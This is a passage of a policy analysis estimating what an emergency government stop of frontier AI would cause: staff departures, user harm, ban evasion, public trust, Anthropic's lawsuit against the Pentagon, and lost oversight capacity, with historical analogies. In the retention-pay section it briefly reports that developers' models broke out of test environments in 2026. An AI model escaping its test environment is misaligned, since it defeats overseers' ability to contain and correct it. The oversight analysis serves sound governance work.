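Staff would find it harder to overturn a government order this way. If all of a company's staff leave, its board has nothing left to govern, but the Commerce Secretary would still run a department. A FRONTIER Act order might also bind a company that hired the whole team to continue work on the same model. Staff would have the best chance if they persuaded Congress or the White House that they were about to take their skills abroad.

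OpenAI later lost many of its safety staff. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic after complaining that safety had taken second place to products. By August, about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The November crisis can't fully explain departures six months or more later, but it removed several of the directors most likely to support those people in a dispute. A failed attempt to restrain a company can leave it with fewer cautious staff, and leave outsiders with fewer people to warn them.

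### What happened to stem-cell scientists after 2001

A longer stop raises a different fear, that talent will gradually move to other countries. The best evidence comes from biology. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The decision surprised scientists, and many disagreed with it, as AI researchers might with an emergency stop. But the limit was much milder than a stop, because scientists could still do the same work with private or state money.

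Aaron Levine surveyed 365 stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and 1,029 biomedical scientists in less contentious fields a few months later. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as the other laboratory heads to have had a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. Levine published these results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) excerpts the paper.

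The offers alone don't establish an exodus, because scientists may decline them and a fashionable field attracts offers anyway. The stem-cell laboratory heads were also more likely to be immigrants (35%, against 20% in the other group), which may account for some of the foreign offers. The addresses on scientists' published papers show only a brief and statistically uncertain rise in moves abroad, in 2003.

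The survey also asked scientists to name the three states where they would most like to work. *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences* (Levine, 2007) found that states with supportive policies made up 66% of stem-cell scientists' choices and 32% of the other group's. A supportive policy raised a state's appeal to stem-cell scientists, relative to the other group, by 10 to 14 percentage points, while a restrictive policy had no detectable effect. The analysis covers only 19 states, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that forecasters should look for whoever is welcoming displaced researchers. California, where voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, accounted for a third of the job offers to stem-cell scientists.

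Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened to the research itself. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a young field of cell biology that the policy did not touch. In simplified form, they estimated

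$$R = \frac{\text{US growth in stem cells} \,/\, \text{foreign growth in stem cells}}{\text{US growth in RNA interference} \,/\, \text{foreign growth in RNA interference}}$$

Suppose stem-cell research doubles in the United States and grows fivefold abroad, while research on RNA interference grows equally fast in both places. Then $R$ is 0.4, and American stem-cell research is 60% below the level the comparison predicts.

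The actual shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The recovery came mainly from elite universities, which could raise private money, and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. The recovery began before much of the states' money had arrived.

The shortfall was already 51% in 2001, too early for the policy to have caused much of it. Bush announced the policy in August, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the 2001 shortfall to uncertainty around the 2000 election, and scientists may well have avoided a field that they expected the next president to restrict. But if something else was holding American researchers back, the study's estimate of the policy's effect wrongly includes that too.

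Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall loss. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, and American authors' share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference. The two studies are compatible because only 42 papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so an early slump barely affects the total. The loss seems to have been real but temporary.

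The research moved more than the scientists did. California came to produce 30% of American papers, and nearly 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author. Vakili and colleagues also accept Moon and Cho's finding, in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (2014), that the United States lost some ground in creating new cell lines, the work Bush had refused to fund.

An emergency stop would be harder to get around than a limit on funding, because no private donor could pay a halted developer to continue and few places have enough compute for frontier training. Countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan are a closer comparison, because their laws or social norms restricted human embryonic stem cell research itself. The ten such countries in Vakili and colleagues' study produced 25% of papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. A lasting ban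 on research can therefore hold back a country's work far more than a limit on who pays for it.

### How readily AI researchers move

AI researchers change employers much more readily than they change countries. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic still had 80% of its new hires after two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If departures are spread evenly, about 10% of such staff leave OpenAI in any six months, and about 5% leave Anthropic. These are rough baselines for a six-month stop.

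Competitors can also hire several people at once. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers within weeks, with signing bonuses that Altman put at $100 million. Departures can be short-lived. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, which Murati started after leaving OpenAI in 2024, went back to OpenAI together.

Movement to China looks much slower. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Levine's *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found something similar in biology, where China appealed to American-based researchers across many fields, but mostly to those of Chinese origin.

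A stop that singled out foreign staff could change this pattern, although those who left might first go to another American company. Shunyu Yao, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, partly because Anthropic had described China as an adversarial nation. An order that barred foreigners from all American developers would remove that option and make a move abroad much more likely.

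### Researchers who leave because nobody stops

Continuing development also drives people away. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on training models at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left the industry altogether. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

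*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up equity that would have vested in two more. Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, when they presumably already had their shares. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so the sacrifice was not total, but a retention bonus probably would not have changed the decision.

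Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he stayed. Two people with similar fears can make opposite choices, depending on whether they think they can do more good inside the company or outside it.

Amodei's September essay appeared four days after the resignation, and TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* begins its account of the calls for a slowdown with Coxon. Martin also gives weight to the Hugging Face breach and to evidence that people were trying to use AI to build biological weapons. The resignation probably affected when the companies spoke up, but they had other reasons to do so.

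A stop could keep some people who would otherwise follow Coxon. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on November conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and some insiders wanted them to stop training new ones. We can't tell from these anonymous accounts what share of the staff feels this way, and people who want the whole industry to stop may still object when only their own employer has to. Still, a forecast should subtract the resignations a stop prevents from those it causes. If ambitious capability researchers leave and worried safety researchers stay, the company could be slower but more careful after the stop.

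### When people are likely to leave

People are most likely to leave when a halt has no clear end, when it bans the work they most want to do, and when a rival can offer them the same work and enough compute. An order covering every American developer would leave no such rival in the United States, so it should cause fewer moves between American companies and more moves abroad or out of the field.

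Equity can encourage employees to stay or to leave. Unvested shares give them a reason to stay, but a weaker one if the stop lowers the share price. Anthropic is now a public company, so its employees would see the price fall the same day. Those with vested shares they can sell may also be rich enough to leave whenever they like. OpenAI has delayed its own share sale, which gives its staff a stronger reason to protect the company's value, and perhaps to fight the stop.

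Retention pay works best on engineers and on researchers who expect to resume their projects. The company should pay it some months after the halt ends, because a bonus paid on the last day of the halt gives people no reason to stay afterward. It also has to be large enough to compete with a rival's signing bonus. But money can't replace compute for a researcher who fears falling behind the field, and it would not have kept Coxon.

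Allowing safety work addresses that problem more directly. An order can stop training that makes a model stronger while letting staff study the fault, test monitoring systems and improve security. Capability researchers have useful skills for this work, and they would keep their colleagues and some access to compute. After their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, so at least some staff had clear work to do during the pause. The order must define the permitted work carefully, because a developer could describe almost any experiment as safety research.

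Nobody has published a count of departures during an AI stop, so these starting estimates are judgements. They are for a case where the government halts training at one American developer and staff are still paid, and they include only departures above the baseline.

| Stop | Extra capability researchers who leave within six months of its start | Main destination |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days, with a stated repair and permitted safety work | 0–3% | US rivals |
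| Six months, with permitted safety work and retention pay | 3–12% | US rivals |
| Six months, with neither and no clear end | 10–25% | US rivals, then new companies and other countries |

The estimates for safety researchers should be lower, and could be negative, if they keep access to the models. A threat by staff to leave together has perhaps a 5% chance of getting a government order lifted early. If a board halts the company's main project against the chief executive's wishes and refuses to say why, the same threat probably has closer to a 50% chance of getting the halt lifted early.

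## Estimate the harm to users and the public and political reaction

Far more people use a frontier model than work on it, and most of them would learn of an emergency stop when the model stopped working. Some would lose money or a service they need. Others would get around the order, lose trust in whoever issued it, or organise against it. These effects need separate estimates because one can be large while another is small. For example, a ban that everyone quickly evaded would do little economic harm but would damage the credibility of the agency that issued it.

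| Response | What to measure before the stop | What to measure during and after it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from losing the service | Who depends on the model, and what their fallback costs | Extra delays, costs and injuries, compared with similar users who kept access |
| Evasion | Whether a working copy will exist anywhere | Use of tools that hide location, resold accounts, copied weights |
| Loss of trust | Trust in the agency that would give the order | The same question again, and willingness to accept another order |
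| Organised opposition | Who loses most, and which legal claims they could bring | Lawsuits, court briefs, votes, and campaigns to lift or prolong the stop |

### What people lose when a service stops

Japan's nuclear shutdown after the 2011 Fukushima accident is one of the best-measured shutdowns of an essential service. Every reactor in the country had stopped within 14 months. Power companies restarted old plants and imported more fuel, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Fossil-fuel power cost more, so electricity prices rose.

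Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, linked the price rise to deaths, using monthly data from 21 large Japanese cities for 2007 to 2014. Regions had depended on nuclear power to very different degrees, and the government approved their price increases at different times, so the economists could compare places where prices had jumped with places where they hadn't yet. Households cut their electricity use one to two months after an increase, mostly in winter. Most heating in Japan runs on electricity, and the economists found that cold months caused more deaths when electricity was more expensive.

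They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of the population, which implies over 4,500 deaths nationwide. By comparison, projections put deaths from the accident's radiation at 130. A Cato Institute brief (2020) on an earlier version of the study adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

But this is the wrong comparison for judging the shutdown, because closing other reactors could only prevent another accident, not undo the first. If a repeat would have killed about 1,360 people, counting deaths from radiation and evacuation, the shutdown had to prevent more than three repeats in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Someone who feared a much worse accident could still defend the shutdown.

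The price figures also need a baseline. Tokyo's electricity prices rose 38% between January 2011 and December 2014, but Okinawa's rose 14% even though it had no nuclear power, partly because oil was expensive. The shutdowns probably account for about 24 percentage points of Tokyo's increase.

Neidell and colleagues attribute the extra deaths to higher electricity prices, which led people to use less electricity in cold weather. An AI stop could cause similarly indirect harm. A clinic that loses a cheap model may use an expensive one for emergency triage and drop its follow-up calls to elderly patients, and nobody will report that as an outage. The harm may also be delayed, as price increases were in Japan, where companies had to try to cut costs before they could apply to raise prices.

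A rough estimate of economic harm multiplies four numbers: the users cut off, the share without a good substitute, the daily loss to each user in that share, and the days until they find one. If 10 million users are cut off and 2% of them have no good substitute, a loss of $50 a day each for 10 days comes to $100 million. An incident that did that much economic damage would count under the Kill Switch Act, so a stop could do as much harm as the smallest incident that justifies it. The share without a substitute deserves the most research. Hua found no measurable loss of output among programmers in June, but they could fall back on Opus 4.8.

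### When a better model is no substitute

Some users want one particular model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then ended developers' access to it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The protests may have kept GPT-4o available to some users for about six more months, although OpenAI might have kept it for a while anyway.

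*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of the protest posts. In 402 of them, or 27%, the writer was attached to the model as a companion or something close to it. Others had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Many objected mainly to having no choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English. One Japanese user had cried all morning, while an English-speaking user found the new model worse at reasoning.

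This evidence doesn't show how common such attachment is, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post, but it does show that attached users organise. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts by theme and found that 11% were about collective action and another 10% about users' rights and AI governance.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. That opposition would matter a great deal if the model turned out to be dangerous. Attachment takes time to form, so a planner should expect less of it for a model three days old, as Fable was, than for one that people have talked to every night for a year. Letting users export their conversations and telling them when to expect a decision on the model's return would address some practical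 complaints, but would do little for users in distress, such as the person who cried all morning.

### How quickly people get round a ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and it took effect the next day. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed available. It used the same difference-in-differences method as Hua's study of Fable. Its preferred measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install.

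Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points for two working days, roughly half the usual level of about 2.4%. Over the next three working days, the difference was small and statistically undetectable.

The halving of output amounts to about a dozen fewer programmers publishing a release each day, because releases are rare and fewer than a thousand of the Italians listed an organisation. Their total activity on GitHub didn't change detectably, and neither did the output of Italians who listed no organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban with its own measure of productivity and found a fall of 8.7% immediately afterwards, which is a safer starting figure.

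Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways round the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points above the expected level on a scale of 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged 21 points above it. Use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 10% through unlisted entry points called "bridges", which are harder to block, but ordinary Tor use barely changed. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches returned to normal once Italy lifted the ban.

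Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost two days finding a workaround and then worked as before. That is plausible, but some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT or switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was still available according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Searches for VPNs show interest, but no one counted how many programmers regained access to ChatGPT.

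Evasion also hides part of the harm. If a share $v$ of users keep their access and lose nothing, the loss to those who are really cut off is

$$\text{true loss} = \frac{\text{measured loss}}{1 - v}$$

With half the users evading the ban, the 8.7% fall would mean a loss of about 17% for the rest.

VPNs worked because ChatGPT was still running everywhere else, but they were no use in June 2026, when Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone. A forecast of evasion therefore depends mainly on whether a working copy will still be online somewhere. If the order covers only certain countries, nationalities or customers, a rough guess is that 20% to 50% of regular users might regain access within a week. If the developer shuts the model down worldwide, almost nobody will regain access unless someone has stolen the weights. People will then turn to other models, which is substitution and belongs in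 a different estimate.

### Whether people lose trust after a safety pause

The best evidence on how a pause affects public trust comes from vaccines. In March 2021, 17 European Union countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The EU's medicines regulator declared it safe on 18 March, and most countries resumed immediately. In April the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* attributes the pause to six reports of a rare clot in recently vaccinated people. Many people feared the pauses would turn the public against vaccination in general.

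In Luxembourg and the surrounding areas, willingness to get vaccinated fell steeply for days, but reinstating the vaccine substantially restored it. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, found this using a survey that was already running. They compared people who responded just before the regulator's statement with those who responded just after, since chance largely determined who was in each group. In the Netherlands, de Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, collected 2,628 survey responses shortly before and after the suspension. At least some of their measures of intentions, feelings and trust in the campaign did not change significantly.

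In the United States, the pause did not detectably speed up the rise in hesitancy among unvaccinated adults. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 of them. The share who were hesitant, meaning they would wait or refuse, rose by 0.7 points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off.

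Even that rise occurred partly because people who wanted the vaccine were getting it and leaving the unvaccinated group. This would have raised the hesitant share of those left even if nobody had changed their mind. Multiplying the survey's figures gives the hesitant share of everyone who answered.

| | Before the pause | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, as a share of all respondents | 68% | 64% | 61% |
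| Hesitant, as a share of the unvaccinated | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Hesitant and unvaccinated, as a share of all respondents | 42% | 43% | 40% |

Hesitancy, in the bottom row, hardly changes. It might have fallen sooner without the pause, but there is no comparable country without the pause to check against. The average also hides differences between groups. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling, but it rose during the pause and then levelled off.

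Distrust can also be limited to one product. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites a study by Deiana and others, who found that Italians moved from the AstraZeneca vaccine to Pfizer's, especially where people had been searching for information about side effects. A halted AI model may likewise have fewer customers when it returns, while AI use in general continues.

Medicines regulators had established procedures for reviewing side effects, published their reasons and reached a decision within days. An AI agency would lack these advantages. Salmon and colleagues found that the effect of the pause depended on how much people already trusted the health authorities. Public trust in the authorities on AI is low. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll in which 31% of American adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI,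 and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Trust would probably fall further than the vaccine studies found, and recover more slowly.

### What happened when Anthropic took the Pentagon to court

Users mostly complain or switch to another product, but a company can sue. The most instructive case is only a partial stop, because Anthropic's models stayed on sale and its research continued.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government shut it out of defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the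 limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed:

- In California, a judge blocked the government on 27 March while the case went on, as Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.
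- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

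The California ruling shows how an emergency order could fail in court. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, the company it portrayed as a saboteur. The court found that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for its criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse it from hearing the company first. An agency facing a real emergency could show urgency, but it would need to record its evidence before acting.

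Thayer (2026) made a serious counterargument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The Washington judges were also reluctant to overrule the Pentagon during a war, and in April they described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Courts would probably defer at least as much to an order that cited an imminent catastrophe.

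Support for Anthropic formed within days. By 17 March, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, technology trade groups, civil-liberties organisations and 149 former judges. Competitors gain when a company is shut out, but their staff may fear that their own company will be next. Many of these supporters would probably not have defended a company whose model had just hurt somebody.

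This case matters for the FRONTIER Act, which bars courts from reviewing a provisional order unless the developer brings a constitutional claim. Anthropic won in California partly on constitutional claims, and the first judge to rule in its favor took 18 days. A developer that could plausibly allege retaliation might get a 45-day order blocked weeks before it expired. In June, Anthropic instead negotiated over a jailbreak and got its models back in 19 days. Companies have good reason to negotiate when there is a problem they can fix, and to sue when they think the government wants to punish them.

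### Opposition in Washington

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that after the AI companies' own leaders called for a slowdown, President Trump pushed back in September 2026 because of the risk that China would gain an advantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made much the same case against a moratorium.

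But they were rejecting a general slowdown, and the same administration had blocked two Anthropic models in June. Officials who oppose a moratorium might still order a stop, though they seem more likely to aim it at a single company, on national-security grounds and at short notice. The developer's lobbyists would then probably appeal to the officials' stated fear of China, pressing them to end the stop by counting the weeks lost to Chinese rivals.

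Political pressure can also prolong a stop. The Fukushima accident revived Japan's anti-nuclear movement. Two reactors ran for a little over a year from July 2012, but the rest stayed shut until August 2015, when one in Kyushu restarted. The forecast should include some chance that an AI stop outlasts the fault that caused it.

### The false-alarm problem

If a stop seems needless, officials may find the next one harder to order. Suppose people think an agency is equally likely to be careful, in which case 80% of its stops are justified, or jumpy, in which case 30% are. They would expect 55% of its stops to be justified. Then one turns out to be needless. The chance that the agency is careful falls to

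$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 22\%$$

and people now expect its next stop to be justified only 41% of the time. If the first stop had proved justified, they would have expected 66%.

A successful stop often looks needless because the disaster doesn't happen. If the public sees proof for only half of the justified stops, a lack of proof is much weaker evidence against the agency. Someone who took that into account would lower their expectation only from 55% to 51%. Most people won't make this calculation, and a company that wants its product back has a strong incentive to encourage the harsher judgment. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same software flaws, and some users were angry at the government for a while.

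An agency can reduce this problem by making the danger visible afterwards. It can have the developer preserve the halted model, let independent testers try to reproduce the fault, and publish the result even if it is embarrassing. The vaccine studies are somewhat encouraging, since willingness to take the vaccine recovered in Luxembourg after a trusted regulator had reviewed the evidence. But the studies didn't ask whether people would accept another suspension, and no one has yet measured how one AI false alarm would affect the next order.

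After a visible incident, officials may instead have too much support for a stop. Several other countries closed reactors soon after Fukushima. A stop that follows a widely reported AI accident could likewise spread to models that don't have the same fault.

### What polls on slowing AI can predict

In three polls this year, most Americans said AI is moving too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share at 63% in February. An Economist/YouGov poll put it at 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, Labow's poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points, found 64% overall, with 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

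These questions differ in wording, so small changes in the results aren't meaningful. The figure was about the same in late September as in February, even though the June suspension, the Hugging Face breach and the companies' calls for restraint all happened in between. Perhaps most people paid little attention or had already made up their minds. A forecaster who expects one incident to transform public opinion should explain why the Hugging Face breach didn't.

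The warnings about China seem to persuade fewer voters than politicians. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported for Fox News that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. Of the polls here, this is the most useful for forecasting the public reaction to a stop because it is the only one that distinguishes slowing from stopping.

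Polls like these can predict the first few days of public reaction reasonably well. An order presented as a temporary safety measure would probably begin with majority support, including from many Republicans. The polls don't show whether that support would last once people lost a tool they use at work. They are also a poor guide to what Congress will do, because the leaders of the party in power oppose a slowdown that 54% of Republicans might welcome.

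A planner could learn more from a survey experiment that describes one specific order to each respondent and randomly varies the reason for the order, the official in charge, how long it lasts and whether the respondent's own assistant stops working. The differences in support would show which of these matters most. The agency could run the experiment before any emergency.

Until someone does, the estimates below are judgements. They are for a 45-day federal order against one widely used model that leaves the developer's older models on sale.

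| Event | After a public incident, with the evidence published | On an official's judgement, with the evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Most Americans support the order in its first week | 80% | 45% |
| The developer sues before the order ends | 20% | 60% |
| A court blocks the order before it ends | 2% | 15% |
| Congress passes a law within a year to restrict such orders | 2% | 7% |

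## Estimate what overseers will no longer see

A developer fighting a stop order in court has little reason to keep showing outsiders what it is building. Outsiders depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier AI, so a stop can reduce oversight capacity, meaning the access, staff, information and legal powers that overseers use to see and correct what a developer does. If that happens, overseers may miss a danger at the stopped company or a rival, and they will find it harder to tell whether the stop worked.

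### How overseers lose sight of the work

Voluntary access can end within days of an order. The company's lawyers will probably want to approve everything shared outside the company, because a test result given to a friendly evaluator could become a reason to renew the order.

Staff leave when a halt has no clear end, and over the following months some safety researchers may leave too. These researchers answer evaluators' questions and know which internal results are alarming. Without them to ask, evaluators will learn much less, even if they can still log in.

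Work may also move to where overseers can't see it. Customers who switch to an open-weight model on their own machines are no longer covered by the developer's checks for misuse. Researchers may join a foreign company that has never let an evaluator in. An American company could also keep working in secret, but under the FRONTIER Act its managers would risk prison, so secret sites are a bigger worry when the developer is a government.

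The slowest effect is on companies that nobody has stopped. If they see a rival lose its main product for six weeks after reporting an incident, they may report fewer incidents of their own.

A planner can list what is visible before the stop, and through whom. At the end of 2026, the list for a leading American developer looks roughly like this:

| What outsiders can see | Who sees it | Does it depend on the developer's cooperation? |
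|---|---|---|
| How released models behave | Anyone with an account, including rivals and academics | Only in that the model must stay on sale |
| How unreleased models behave | Invited evaluators and government testers | Yes |
| How much AI is speeding up research | Invited evaluators, at a few companies | Yes |
| Incidents that hurt an outsider | The victim, and then often the press | No |
| Incidents inside the company | Staff, and state officials if the company reports them | Yes, unless someone leaks |
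| Misuse by customers | The developer's own monitoring team | Yes, and nobody monitors downloaded copies |
| What worries the staff | Journalists and whistleblowers' lawyers | No |
| Chips, buildings and power supply | Chip makers, grid operators, satellite companies | Very little |

The strongest models are the hardest for overseers to observe without the developer's help. If overseers lost that help, they would still know how many chips a company had, but little about what it was doing with them.

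### What inspectors lost in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Nuclear inspections provide the best record of what happens to oversight after a forced stop. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors were visiting the site, and French technicians were due to work there for years. After the strike, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood. Inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared, but they had no right to look in the other buildings. They discovered the programme, which by then employed thousands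 of people, only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them much stronger powers.

Historians disagree about how much of this the strike caused. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before 1981 and that the strike triggered one. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention a few months later, and Jafar then led the enrichment work. But Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons to counter Israel's. If so, the strike may mainly have forced Iraq onto a slower route, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was slower and harder. The answer depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. In either case, Iraq moved the work from a site that foreigners could watch to buildings they could not enter.

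In North Korea, economic pressure was enough to end inspections. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and inspectors stayed to verify the freeze. In October 2002, American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme elsewhere, and in November the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil supplied under the deal. North Korea then broke the IAEA's seals, disabled the agency's cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003.

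Inspectors lost track of about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Still, inspectors had never seen the enrichment work that started the dispute, so their expulsion can't explain all of the secrecy.

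On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Seventeen months later, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In the latest quarter, they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the bombing started, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency cannot establish how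 much there is now or where it is. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

Some of this loss predates the strikes. Iran had been cutting back inspectors' access since 2021, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, so the baseline is partial access. Inspectors now know much less about the programme, but it can probably also do less, because the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

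### Where the comparison with AI fails

A loss of access is less likely with an American developer than in nuclear cases such as Iran, at least for the government that orders the stop. That government can send officials to the developer's offices the same afternoon, and the developer needs its permission to sell its product again.

In other respects, AI overseers are worse off than nuclear inspectors. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation". But outside evaluators mostly see unreleased AI models by invitation, which a developer can withdraw without breaking any law.

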